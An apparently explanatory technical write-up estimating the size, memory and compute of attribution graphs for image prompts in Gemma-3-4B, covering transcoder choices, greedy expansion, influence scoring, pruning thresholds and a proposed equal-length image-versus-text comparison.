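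The transcoders also take up a fixed amount of memory, whatever the prompt. Each transcoder of Yang and colleagues has 163,840 features, and each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 2,560 numbers each. Over 34 layers this comes to about 28.5 billion numbers, or 57 GB at two bytes per number, while the model itself takes about 8 GB. The narrower transcoders of Damianos and colleagues would take about 14 GB.

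### Time

To find the edges into one target node, the software runs a backward pass. It starts from the target's input and works down through the layers, calculating how much a small change in the residual stream at each layer and position would change that input. The result at each layer and position is a vector, g. For a source feature s with activation a(s) and decoder vector d(s), the edge weight is

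A(s→t) = a(s) × (d(s) · g)

One pass therefore gives all the incoming edges of a target, however many sources it has. Hanna and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that measured each active feature's total effect on the output by setting features to zero one at a time and rerunning the model for each.

The backward pass also takes less compute than one in training, because MLP outputs are held constant and the calculation runs only through attention and the residual stream. For a target in a low layer, it covers only the layers below that target.

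Since error and embedding nodes have no incoming edges, only features and logits need a pass:

backward passes = TLk + logits

The text question needs 32,640 passes for its features, and the image prompt needs 450,432. Each pass also takes longer in the image prompt because it covers 276 positions instead of 20. If the time for a pass grows in proportion to the number of positions, the total work grows by a factor of 13.8², or about 190. The actual factor may be smaller because a GPU may handle very short prompts inefficiently, or larger because the part of attention that compares pairs of positions grows faster than the prompt.

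Software runs many of these passes together in a batch. With 256 targets per batch, the features of the text question take 128 batches and those of the image prompt take 1,760. Larger batches need more working memory. With 256 targets, the vectors g at one layer take about 26 MB for the text question and 362 MB for the image prompt. A researcher may therefore have to use smaller batches for the image prompt, which increases the number of batches further.

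Yang and colleagues report that building a graph for an image and a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100, with at most 7,500 feature nodes. A full graph would need 60 times as many passes, which would take about 20 hours if the time grew in proportion. It could take less, because the 20 minutes, for which they give no breakdown, may include time that doesn't depend on the number of passes, such as loading transcoders from disk.

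*ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of attribution graphs, traced 10,000 text-only arithmetic prompts in about six hours on four GPUs, or about nine GPU-seconds per prompt. It used a larger model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, but its nodes were MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. *ADAG* also rewrote the tracing code to batch more of the calculations and remove unnecessary waiting between CPU and GPU. The gap between nine seconds and 20 minutes therefore can't be attributed to the image alone.

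### What circuit-tracer computes and stores

Hanna and colleagues describe the library's output as a graph object containing an adjacency matrix of direct effects between input, feature, error and logit nodes. They warn that the number of active features grows linearly with input length, which slows the calculation and makes the matrix "prohibitively large". The library therefore lets users limit the number of features for which it runs a backward pass.

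The documentation for *circuit-tracer* version 0.5.0 lists default limits of 7,500 features and ten logits, and a default batch size of 256. This release comes from a fork, a separately maintained copy of the code, so defaults in the main repository may differ.

The documentation doesn't give the exact shape of the matrix the library creates at runtime, so any memory estimate has to assume one. If the matrix has one row for each feature or logit that gets a backward pass and one column for every possible source, the image prompt needs 7,510 rows and about 460,000 columns at the default limit. That takes 6.9 GB with two-byte weights or 13.8 GB with four-byte weights, compared with 423 GB for the full matrix. Measuring peak memory on a short prompt would help check this estimate before anyone relies on it to plan a trace.

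By default, the library keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them when needed. Hanna and colleagues say this brings memory use close to that of the original model. That would not be true for Yang and colleagues' transcoders, whose encoders alone take about 28.5 GB at two bytes per number. The documentation also lists a `lazy_encoder` option for loading encoders only when needed.

Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. This advice is for text prompts, and an image prompt may need more memory.

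The documentation lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but they need the library's NNSight backend (the software layer that gives the library access to the model's internals). The documentation describes NNSight as experimental, and as slower and less memory-efficient than the default backend, TransformerLens. Yang and colleagues instead extended TransformerLens to vision-language models, so their 20 minutes is not a reliable guide to how long the standard release would take.

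### Tiles, several images and video

The published examples from Yang and colleagues trace one image at a time, and Damianos and colleagues trace captions of single photographs. The figures for longer prompts in the next table are calculated, with no measured graph to check them against.

Every row uses L = 34, k = 48 and the same 20 text tokens, placed last. The token counts for tiles and frames come from several models, so the rows show how graph size grows with T and don't describe graphs of those models. The calculation treats every tile, crop or frame as a separate image.

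| Prompt | Positions | Nodes | Feature edges, at most | Full matrix, two-byte weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20 | 33,340 | 271 million | 2.2 GB |
| One image of 256 tokens | 276 | 460,092 | 92 billion | 423 GB |
| One page with two crops, 3 × 256 tokens | 788 | 1,313,596 | 528 billion | 3.5 TB |
| Four images, 4 × 256 tokens | 1,044 | 1,740,348 | 874 billion | 6.1 TB |
| Six tiles and an overview, 7 × 256 tokens | 1,812 | 3,020,604 | 2.4 trillion | 18 TB |
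| 32 frames of 66 tokens | 2,132 | 3,554,044 | 3.0 trillion | 25 TB |
| 32 frames of 256 tokens | 8,212 | 13,689,404 | 45 trillion | 375 TB |

Nodes and backward passes grow in proportion to the number of positions. Edges and memory grow roughly with the square of that number, so a clip of 32 frames at 256 tokens each needs nearly 900 times as much memory as a single image.

The edge counts assume that tokens attend in both directions within an image but only backwards between images. A token in the third photograph can therefore receive information from the first, but not the other way round. For n images of m tokens each, the number of pairs among image tokens is

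m² × n(n + 1)/2

Four images have 4 × 256² token pairs within images and 6 × 256² between them, so 60% of the pairs connect different images. In a clip of 32 frames, 94% of the pairs connect different frames, so most of the possible edges in a video graph run from one frame to a later one. If a model also allowed two-way attention between images, the four-image prompt would have about 60% more pairs.

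Under this rule, one large image also allows more edges than several small ones with the same total number of tokens. The 32 small frames contain 2,112 image tokens and allow about 2.3 million pairs among them, while a single image with 2,112 tokens would allow almost 4.5 million. The number of nodes would be the same in both cases, and so would the size of the full matrix, because it includes cells for impossible edges.

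Text between the images, such as a timestamp before each frame, adds positions but doesn't change the order in which frames can influence each other. The graph can contain edges from a timestamp to any later frame, and from a frame to any later timestamp, even though the timestamps' text doesn't depend on the frame.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) limits this growth in long conversations by building graphs with one node for each feature in each turn, so T counts turns instead of tokens. It also reduces L by using features from only four layers of a Qwen model. The resulting graph is much smaller but can't show which token within a turn a feature came from.

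### How sliding-window layers limit direct edges

The 1,024-token window of Gemma 3's local layers rules out few direct edges between distant frames. A direct edge can pass through several attention layers, and if any of them is global, the edge can cross any distance.

The model has 561 pairs of a lower source layer and a higher target layer. In 481 of them, at least one of the model's five global layers lies between the source and the target, counting the target's own attention layer. The window can affect only the other 80 pairs, or 14%.

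Even in those 80 combinations, information can travel further than one window, because each local layer can pass it forward by another 1,000 or so positions. A feature in layer 7 can therefore have a direct edge to a feature in layer 8 only if they are at most about 1,000 positions apart, but it can reach features up to about 4,000 positions away in layer 11.

The window removes less than 1% of the possible feature edges for the prompt with six tiles and an overview, about 7% for the 32 frames of 256 tokens, and none for the single image, whose 276 positions all fit inside one window. A researcher can ignore the window when estimating size, but should allow for it when interpreting a missing edge between neighbouring layers.

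When Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders, layer 11 stood out from the local layers around it, and they found its features harder to interpret. They appear to number layers from zero, which would make layer 11 the twelfth layer, a global one. They attribute the difference to its mixing of information from the whole sequence. That explanation fits their training texts, which were 2,048 tokens long, better than a short image prompt, where local layers also reach every earlier position.

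### How the choice of transcoder changes the size

Doubling the number of active features, k, roughly doubles the nodes and backward passes and quadruples the edges and memory. The transcoder's width, its total number of features, has no direct effect on the graph's size because inactive features don't become nodes. The following table compares different transcoders on the 276-position image prompt.

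| Transcoders | Active features per position, all layers | Nodes | Feature edges, at most | Full matrix, two-byte weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, k = 32 | 1,088 | 309,948 | 41 billion | 192 GB |
| Per-layer, k = 48 | 1,632 | 460,092 | 92 billion | 423 GB |
| Per-layer, k = 64 | 2,176 | 610,236 | 163 billion | 745 GB |
| Per-layer, k = 128 | 4,352 | 1,210,812 | 651 billion | 2.9 TB |
| Cross-layer, about 100 in total | 100 | 37,260 | 344 million | 2.8 GB |

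Choosing k = 32 instead of 64 would cut the memory for the full matrix by almost three quarters, and Damianos and colleagues found almost the same reconstruction accuracy at both values. But their test doesn't show whether the smaller graph would still contain the features that matter for a particular answer.

The last row of the table uses Ameisen and colleagues' estimate of "on the order of a hundred" active features per position for their cross-layer transcoders. This estimate covers all layers, whereas k covers only one. At that rate, the image prompt has about 27,600 feature nodes instead of 450,432. With error and embedding nodes, its full graph is only slightly larger than the per-layer graph of the 20-token question. The edge count assumes that the active features are spread evenly over the layers.

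The same assumptions give about a million possible feature edges for 20 text tokens. This agrees with Ameisen and colleagues, who state that edges can reach the millions even for short prompts. The per-layer limit for the same text is far higher, at 271 million, because it includes 1,632 features at each position.

The figures in the cross-layer row may be too low, because Ameisen and colleagues worked with text and used different models (an 18-layer test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku). If image embeddings are as dense in features as Yang and colleagues suspect, a cross-layer transcoder trained on images might need several hundred features per position to reach the same accuracy. At 300 per position, the image prompt's graph would have 92,460 nodes and its matrix would take about 17 GB, still far less than with per-layer transcoders at k = 48.

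The decoders of a cross-layer transcoder with as many features as the transcoders of Yang and colleagues would take about 500 GB at two bytes per number, compared with 28.5 GB for the per-layer version. Software can keep most of these weights on disk, but the weights must be trained first. The circuit-tracer documentation lists cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS, but only per-layer ones for Gemma 3.

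## Comparing an image prompt with text of the same length

The graph for an image question has about 14 times as many nodes as the graph for the same question in words, but 256 extra tokens of text would add just as many, so this comparison mainly measures length. Using a text prompt that fills the same number of positions as the image prompt removes that difference and can show whether images themselves make a graph larger.

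The table shows both comparisons for Gemma-3-4B with the transcoders of Yang and colleagues (k = 48). All its figures are calculated by arithmetic. A text of 276 tokens is roughly 200 words, or one long paragraph.

| | Question in words | Long text | Image and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 20 | 276 | 276 |
| Nodes | 33,340 | 460,092 | 460,092 |
| Backward passes for features | 32,640 | 450,432 | 450,432 |
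| Position pairs | 210 | 38,226 | 70,866 |
| Feature edges, at most | 271 million | 49 billion | 92 billion |
| Full matrix, two-byte weights | 2.2 GB | 423 GB | 423 GB |

An image prompt and a text prompt of the same length differ only in their numbers of position pairs and possible edges. Their node counts are equal because k is fixed, and are calculated as if every position had all 48 features it is allowed.

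Image and text tokens may not activate the same number of features. With a limit of k = 64, Damianos and colleagues found that rare tokens activated an average of 49.4 features per layer and frequent tokens 35.4. They sorted tokens by frequency, not modality, so the figures don't show whether image tokens activate more features than text tokens. A gap of the same size between image and text would give one graph 40% more feature nodes than the other and almost twice as many possible feature edges.

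### Attention in both directions

Because Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions, the image prompt has 1.85 times as many position pairs as the long text. For an image of m tokens, two-way attention adds m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 32,640 in Gemma 3, however much text surrounds it. This raises the total by the largest percentage when one image fills most of the prompt. With 1,000 text tokens instead of 20, the extra pairs would raise the total by only 4%. With four images and 20 text tokens, they would raise it by 24%, because tokens still can't attend to a later image.

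Not all vision-language models work this way. In the LLaVA models, the attention mask prevents every position, including those of image tokens, from attending to later ones, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues describe in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In such a model, an image prompt and a text of the same length have the same position pairs and the same limit on edges.

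Each extra pair in Gemma 3 is only a possible edge. Yang and colleagues suspect that two-way attention complicates tracing, but they don't report how strongly later image positions influence earlier ones. Anyone with a finished Gemma 3 graph could measure this by adding up the absolute weights of the edges from later to earlier image positions. If the sum were small, two-way attention would raise the upper limit on edges but hardly change the pruned graph.

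### Active features and reconstruction error

An image token may be harder than a word to describe with a few features. If so, the effect on the graph would depend on the transcoder. A transcoder that keeps every activation above a threshold would use more features for the image token, which would add nodes to the graph. A transcoder with a fixed k would use at most k features, and the error node would account for whatever they don't reconstruct. The number of error nodes would stay the same, but they would carry more of the influence.

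The most direct measurements inside a language model come from sparse autoencoders. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a CLIP vision encoder to Gemma-2-2B, a text model, through a single linear layer. They trained only that layer, so they could still use the existing sparse autoencoders for the text model. Each image took up 256 positions, as in Gemma 3.

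Reconstruction error and the share of active features were measured for 5,000 examples at the image positions, at the text positions of the same prompt, and in a text-only version that stated the answer in words before asking the question. In the early layers, image tokens had higher error and more active features than text. The difference disappeared around layer 18 of 26.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in two sizes of Gemma 2. But in Llama 3.1 8B, image tokens kept a higher error and more active features than text tokens through every layer. They then retrained the connecting layer with an added penalty for vectors that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. After this, image tokens matched text tokens on both measures from the first layer onwards. The images were the same, so the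 original gap must have depended on how the connecting layer converted them into vectors for the language model.

The autoencoders in both studies were trained only on text, which put image tokens at a disadvantage. *Line of Sight* (2025) instead used autoencoders trained mostly on images with captions. It replaced the model's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions and tested the model on questions about images. Replacing the vectors at all image positions lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing them at every position, text included, lowered it to near chance. The paper attributes this drop to the difference between the simple captioning instructions in training and the multiple-choice questions in the test. Together, these results suggest that reconstruction error depends at least as much on the autoencoder's training data as on modality.

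Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders on 144,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each and 216,000 examples with one image each. That works out to about 295 million text tokens, not counting captions and questions, and 55 million image tokens. For comparison, they also trained transcoders on text alone. These left a larger share of the variance unexplained in every layer, and the gap was widest in the middle layers.

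This doesn't establish that image tokens are easier to reconstruct than text, because Yang and colleagues tested each set of transcoders on its own kind of data, and the measure divides the error by the variance of that data. Mixing two different groups can raise the variance without improving any reconstruction. Suppose image and text outputs each have a variance of 1 and an error of 0.1, and their means are 2 apart. If the two groups are equally large, their combined variance is 2, and the unexplained share falls from 0.1 to 0.05 although the error is unchanged. Separate figures for image and text positions would avoid this problem, but Damianos and colleagues give only averages over both.

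A count of active features is hard to interpret by itself because it varies widely between studies of vision encoders. *Prisma* (2025), which describes a toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports about 500 or more active features per patch in one CLIP encoder, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small, an early text model. But the autoencoders in *Beyond Semantics* (2026) averaged about 30 active features per token in each of twelve vision encoders, including three CLIP models, which is well within the GPT-2 range. Autoencoder designers can trade sparsity for accuracy, so neither count is a fixed property of images. *Prisma* lists patch size and training methods borrowed from language models as possible reasons for its high count.

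Image tokens also differ from one another. *Beyond Semantics* looked separately at outlier tokens, whose vectors are unusually long. In a large SigLIP 2 encoder, these tokens had an average of 13.6 active features, compared with 29.6 for all tokens, and their unexplained share of variance was 0.001, compared with 0.042. The Gemma graphs leave out the encoder, where these measurements were made. If such differences persist in the language model, a threshold transcoder would give some image positions far fewer nodes than others.

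The closest thing to a comparison between modalities in actual attribution graphs comes from FLUX.1, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over several steps. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced this model. In the part of the model it traced, image and text positions have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention. Each graph explains one feature instead of an output token. When that feature was at an image position, features in the pruned graph accounted for 46% of its input and error nodes for 30%. When it was at a text position, features accounted for 84%.

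Poor reconstruction of images may not be the only cause of this large gap. The error nodes in these graphs also include truncation error, which is influence from features whose inputs the software left untraced when it reached its limit. An image with 1,024 positions has many more such features than a short prompt does. Image and text positions also had different transcoders and different MLPs. A vision-language model such as Gemma 3 uses one MLP per layer for both, so the 46% and 84% figures can't be used as estimates for it.

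### Repeated features and near-duplicates

Neighbouring parts of an image often look alike, which can add redundant nodes in two ways. The same feature can be active at many positions, such as across an animal's fur, or several features with almost the same meaning can be active together. Merging positions can combine the copies of a single feature, but it leaves near-duplicate features as separate nodes.

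Yang and colleagues noticed frequent near-duplicates while reading graphs, but they give no count and no comparison with text. They also write that, in typical or unfavourable cases, the 256 tokens of an image may explain no more than a single text token. They are discussing the search for examples that show what a feature means, which is harder with images because most pictures are too simple for each token to activate different features. They weren't measuring graph size, so the remark doesn't imply that an image adds only one token's worth of nodes.

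In *DifFRACT*, graphs for features at image positions had a median of 10,356 nodes. When Mazur and colleagues merged the nodes that represented the same feature at different positions, the count fell by about a factor of ten. Each feature therefore had about ten copies on average, even though the software had already dropped sources with weak effects. Their main results don't give the same reduction for text positions, so they don't show whether image graphs contain more copies than text graphs. A long text also repeats features. For instance, a feature for French could be active at most words of a French paragraph.

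Work on making models faster offers indirect evidence. *Moving Beyond Diversity* (2026) tested a method for choosing which image tokens to keep in LLaVA-1.5. With 32 of the usual 576 tokens, the model kept about 98% of its performance on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and POPE, which asks whether certain objects are in a picture. Most of the image tokens were evidently unnecessary for these questions, but the result doesn't show how the model uses all 576 when it has them. It might rely on a few tokens and ignore the rest, or gather a little of the same information from each.

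### What redundancy does to the pruned graph

Those two possibilities would produce very different pruned graphs. Suppose a feature for otters supplies a total effect of 6 on the answer. In a text, it may be active only at the word "otter", and a rule that keeps 80% of the influence keeps one node. In a photograph, the otter may cover 60 positions, each supplying 0.1. The same rule then keeps 48 nodes. But if one position supplies 5 and the other 59 share the remaining 1, the rule again keeps only one. All three graphs have the same total effect. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores every other feature.)

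In the captions that Damianos and colleagues traced, nouns and adjectives depended on a small subset of image regions. They also removed the one, five or ten highest-ranked image tokens and measured the change in the caption word's probability. In their published examples, the probability dropped clearly when they removed ten tokens, or 4% of the image. However, they present the traces as individual examples and don't report how much of the total influence the chosen regions carried. Their irrelevant photographs hardly connected to the answer, which suggests that a pruned graph can contain almost no image nodes even when the prompt includes an image.

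Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between chosen groups of positions in four LLaVA models, a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Their results suggest that question tokens take in general information from the whole image in the lower layers, then information about the objects the question concerns in the middle layers. The higher layers then pass the combined result to the last position. An attribution graph of such a model might therefore have influence spread over many image positions in its lower layers and concentrated on a few in its middle layers. Blocking attention to a whole region can't show how many features within it mattered, so the experiments don't predict a node count.

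The few positions that matter may lie outside the object. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the image token that most strongly activated an object's feature fell inside the box human annotators had drawn around that object. It did so 93% of the time with Gemma-2-2B and the DINOv2 encoder, which learned from images alone, but 20% of the time with CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions. They did not test Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder, which also learned by matching images to text. If it behaves like CLIP, an object's features may also be active across the background, which would add to the number of copies.

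Position counts can also be a poor guide to the pruned graph because the same number of positions can contribute different amounts of attribution. At each of four steps of image generation, Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 features at image positions. The number of image and text positions stayed the same, but the share of attribution from image positions rose from 10% at the first step to 95% at the last. Generation starts from noise, so the image positions had little to contribute early on. Image positions could also contribute little in a vision-language model given a blank or irrelevant picture.

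Published sizes of pruned graphs can't settle the question either. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned text graph often contains hundreds of nodes, while the image graphs of Yang and colleagues usually contain fewer than 2,000 features. This difference may not come from the images, because the two groups used different models, transcoder types and prompt lengths, and Yang and colleagues also capped the number of features.

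### A fair test

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of attribution graphs for image and text prompts of equal length in a vision-language model. Venhoff and colleagues compared image and text inputs in one language model without building graphs. Mazur and colleagues built graphs, but for an image generator, using separate transcoders for each modality.

A test would start with pairs of prompts, one containing a picture and a question, and the other replacing the picture with a written description that supplies the same facts. Venhoff and colleagues used text-only prompts of this kind but did not match the lengths. In this test, the description should fill exactly as many positions as the image and its markers, and both prompts should lead the model to the same answer with similar confidence.

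Repeating a sentence to match the image's token count would artificially duplicate features, and unrelated filler would leave most positions without influence on the output. A detailed description of the image avoids both problems. A second set of pairs could use a question that needs neither the image nor the description, to measure how much irrelevant image and text positions each add to the pruned graph.

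The other conditions should be the same for both prompts:

- the model, the transcoders and the numerical precision;
- the output token that the graph explains;
- the pruning thresholds;
- the hardware and batch size, so that running times are comparable.

With a cap of 7,500 feature nodes, the software explores 1.7% of the features in either 276-position prompt but 23% of those in the 20-token question. The cap therefore distorts a comparison between prompts of different lengths much more than one between prompts of equal length. Even at equal length, 7,500 nodes may capture most of the influence in one graph and much less in the other. A researcher without an uncapped graph should let each trace run until it has explored the same share of influence. The truncation-error nodes in *DifFRACT* are one way to track what remains unexplored.

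Venhoff and colleagues have released the weights of their model, so an uncapped test may be possible with it. Its language model has 26 layers, and the circuit-tracer documentation lists cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2. With 100 active features per position, summed across all layers, a prompt of 276 positions would have about 35,000 nodes, and its full matrix would take about 2.5 GB at two bytes per weight. With 300 active features, the matrix would take about 16 GB. These sizes are calculated estimates and exclude the memory for the model and the transcoders.

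Gemma 2 also attends only to earlier positions, so this test would remove the effect of two-way attention. However, transcoders trained on text would probably reconstruct image tokens badly in the early layers, as the autoencoders did. A second test could use Gemma 3 with the transcoders of Yang and colleagues, which were trained on images, but Gemma 3's attention differs between the two prompts and its full graph is too large for one GPU. Running both tests would help separate the causes.

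A shared pruning threshold could also remove image nodes that matter together, if image nodes tend to have lower scores than text nodes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out that attribution scores for image and text tokens can be on different scales, and its method calibrates them before comparing them. Mazur and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the nodes of each modality separately. A fair test could prune once with a shared threshold and again with separate rankings to see whether the result changes.

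For each prompt, the researcher should report the number of nodes and edges before and after pruning, the share of influence that starts at error nodes, and the running time. The counts should be separate for image and text positions. It would also help to count distinct features. If the image graph kept more nodes but no more distinct features, the extra nodes would be the same features repeated at different positions. If it also kept more distinct features, they could be near-duplicates or reflect real detail in the picture, and the researcher would have to inspect them to tell which.

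The image's pruned graph could be smaller than the text's because poor reconstruction leaves more of the influence at error nodes, where the trace ends. For example, an image graph with 500 nodes and half its influence in errors would explain less than a text graph with 1,000 nodes and a tenth of its influence in errors.

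## Computing the graph within a fixed budget

The full graph for one image and a short question in Gemma-3-4B would need a 423 GB matrix, so researchers compute only part of it. They limit time and memory by using greedy expansion to choose which features get a backward pass. They then prune the computed graph to select the nodes and edges a person will read. Researchers can change the pruning thresholds without running new backward passes, but this cannot recover paths that the expansion never reached.

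### Scoring influence in a five-node graph

Both operations rank nodes by influence, as illustrated by this small example with invented weights. The graph has an embedding E for one image token, a feature F for fur at the same position, and a feature G at the last text position that promotes the word "otter". It also has an error node R and the logit Y for "otter".

| Target | Incoming edges | Sum of absolute weights | Normalised weights |
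|---|---|---|---|
| F | E: 2 | 2 | E: 1.00 |
| G | F: 19, E: −1, R: 5 | 25 | F: 0.76, E: 0.04, R: 0.20 |
| Y | G: 3, F: −1, R: 1 | 5 | G: 0.60, F: 0.20, R: 0.20 |

In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the software drops the signs and divides each weight by the total for its target, so the edges into every node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the normalised weights along it. A node's influence is the summed strength of all its paths to the output. The embedding E has three:

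- E → F → Y: 1 × 0.20 = 0.200
- E → F → G → Y: 1 × 0.76 × 0.60 = 0.456
- E → G → Y: 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024

Its influence is therefore 0.68. By the same method F scores 0.656, G 0.60 and R 0.32.

A real graph has too many paths to list, but a matrix can add them up. Let A hold the normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then A contains all paths of one edge, A² all paths of two edges, and so on. Their sum is

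A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no loops. It stops after A³ in this example and after at most 35 terms in Gemma-3-4B, whose longest path runs from an embedding through one feature in each of the 34 layers to a logit. If p is a row vector with the probability of each logit and zeros elsewhere, then

influence = p × [(I − A)⁻¹ − I]

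The example gives Y a probability of 1. The order of the product is worth checking in any implementation, because the pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues puts the matrix first, which would give every node a score of zero if the rows are targets. Software can avoid the inverse by multiplying p by A up to 35 times and adding the results.

Because the signs are dropped, a high score means that a node matters to the output, but not necessarily that it supports the output. For example, feature F raises the logit through G and lowers it directly, and both paths add to its influence.

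Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence score on 20 text prompts by removing each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the logit, and the feature's activation predicted it worst. This supports ranking features by influence for text prompts, but image prompts would need a separate test because the same feature can be active at so many of their positions.

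### Greedy expansion

The expansion starts with a backward pass from each logit, which gives the edges into the logits and a first estimate of influence. The software then runs passes from the most influential features it hasn't explored yet, updates the estimates and repeats. It stops when it has explored a set number of features, the node cap. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as an option for longer prompts, since it avoids generating a full graph and then discarding most of it.

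Until a feature has had its own pass, its inputs are unknown, so the method counts it as an error node. In the five-node graph, the expansion would go as follows.

| Features explored so far | Influence at unexplored features | Influence at the error node R | Influence at the embedding E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| G | 0.656 | 0.320 | 0.024 |
| G and F | 0 | 0.320 | 0.680 |

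Each row adds up to 1 because exploring a feature only passes its influence on to its sources, so the unexplored column shows how much of the output the software has not yet traced. With a cap of one feature, the software would stop at the middle row and attribute only 2% of the output to the image. One more pass raises that share to 68%.

A node's score can therefore be far too low early on, when its main paths run through features that the software hasn't explored yet. Further exploration can raise the score but never lower it. This problem seems to affect image features in low layers most, because many of their paths to the answer run through features in higher layers.

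The cap can also leave an influential concept unexplored when its influence is split across many image positions. Suppose a text feature has an influence of 0.05 and an otter feature is active at 60 image positions with an influence of 0.005 at each. Together, the otter copies have six times the influence of the text feature, but the expansion ranks each copy separately and explores the text feature first. If the cap falls between them in the ranking, the graph keeps the text feature and leaves all 60 otter copies unexplored. Merging the copies before ranking would avoid this.

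The order also depends on the batch size. A cap of 7,500 features takes 30 batches of up to 256. If the software updates the ranking only between batches, it chooses all the features in a batch from the same scores, so some may be poor choices by the time their passes run.

### Pruning

Pruning starts from the edges that the expansion has computed. It first removes nodes and then removes edges between the nodes that remain.

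The software sorts the nodes by influence score and keeps the highest until they account for about 80% of the total. The four scores in the example add up to 2.256, so the shares are 30% for E, 29% for F, 27% for G and 14% for R. The first three reach 86%, so the software removes R.

Taken literally, the pseudocode keeps only nodes whose running total is at or below 80%. It would therefore discard G, which raises the total from 59% to 86%, and so remove the main route to the answer. Losing one node rarely matters in a graph with thousands of them. Logits also need an explicit exception, because they have no outgoing edges and so their computed influence is zero.

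For the edges, the software normalises the remaining weights again. Without R, G's inputs become 0.95 from F and 0.05 from E, and Y's become 0.75 from G and 0.25 from F. The software then multiplies each edge's weight by the influence of its target, using a logit's probability as its influence. Here the influence is 1 for Y, 0.75 for G and 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.9625 for F.

| Edge | Score | Share of the total | Running total |
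|---|---|---|---|
| E → F | 0.9625 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| G → Y | 0.7500 | 27.6% | 63.1% |
| F → G | 0.7125 | 26.3% | 89.4% |
| F → Y | 0.2500 | 9.2% | 98.6% |
| E → G | 0.0375 | 1.4% | 100% |

The software keeps edges until they reach 98%, so it drops only E → G. The pruned graph has four nodes and four edges, down from five nodes and seven edges.

The 80% is a share of summed scores, not of the effect on the answer. A path through three nodes adds to the scores of all three, so long paths count several times. Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds correspond only "very roughly" to the influence that pruning loses. They call the choice arbitrary and say they made it by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable.

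In their text graphs, the default thresholds typically cut the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though the exact factors depend on prompt length. If edges were spread evenly over the nodes, removing nine in ten nodes would by itself cut the edges 100-fold, and the second pruning step would account for the remaining factor of five. The pruned graph often still has tens of thousands of edges.

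These factors don't carry over to images. A 10-fold cut to the full image graph would leave 46,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read. The expansion has to remove most nodes before pruning begins.

Other users choose different thresholds. Hanna and colleagues use 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges in their code example, while the graph links in their two case studies set the node threshold to 0.6 and 0.7. A lower threshold gives a smaller graph, so readers need to know the thresholds to interpret the size of a pruned graph.

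### The settings of a published image trace

Yang and colleagues give the most complete account of settings for image prompts, from their traces of Gemma-3-4B.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Active features (k) | 48 per layer and position | The number of features available |
| Logits | Up to 10, covering at least 95% of the probability | Where the expansion starts |
| Node cap | 7,500 features | Where the expansion stops |
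| Node threshold | 0.8 | Pruning |
| Edge threshold | 0.98 | Pruning |
| Number format | bfloat16, two bytes | Memory |
| Time on one H100 | 20 minutes for a simple question about an image | |
| Size of the result | Usually under 2,000 features | |

Their description of the method combines exploring the graph and pruning it into one step, in which they add nodes and edges until the graph reaches cumulative influence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98. In the documentation for Hanna and colleagues' library, however, those two numbers are the default pruning thresholds, and the cap of 7,500 is a separate setting. Most likely, the software explored up to 7,500 features and then pruned the result at the default thresholds.

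On that reading, if the expansion ran to the cap, pruning cut the graph from 7,500 features to 2,000 or fewer, a factor of at least 3.75. Most of the reduction came earlier, when the cap left about 443,000 active features unexplored. Yang and colleagues don't state whether the expansion reached the cap or how much influence remained at unexplored features. A reader therefore can't tell from the final size whether the graph is small because the model used few features or because the software stopped exploring at the cap.

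### What a cap of 7,500 covers

Under a fixed cap, the share of active features explored falls as the prompt grows. The figures below are calculated for 34 layers and k = 48.

| Prompt | Active features | Share explored | Explored features per position | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text tokens | 32,640 | 23% | 375 | 680 |
| One image and the text, 276 positions | 450,432 | 1.7% | 27 | 9,384 |
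| One page with two crops, 788 positions | 1,286,016 | 0.58% | 10 | 26,792 |
| Four images, 1,044 positions | 1,703,808 | 0.44% | 7 | 35,496 |
| 32 frames of 66 tokens, 2,132 positions | 3,479,424 | 0.22% | 4 | 72,488 |

With one image, the cap allows an average of 27 features per position, less than one per layer. Exploring 23% of the features, as in the short text, would require raising the cap to 103,500. If the software stores one row per explored feature and one column per possible source, as the earlier estimates assumed, the matrix would take about 95 GB at two bytes per weight, more than an H100 holds.

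A small share of the features may still account for most of the influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of text models, used the same limit on the grounds that the remaining features are unlikely to matter and that larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Assuming that the remaining features matter little seems reasonable for a short text, but it is harder to assume for an image, where one concept may be spread over dozens of copies with a small score each. In a joint review by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list as an open question whether long prompts concentrate influence in a few positions or spread it over many.

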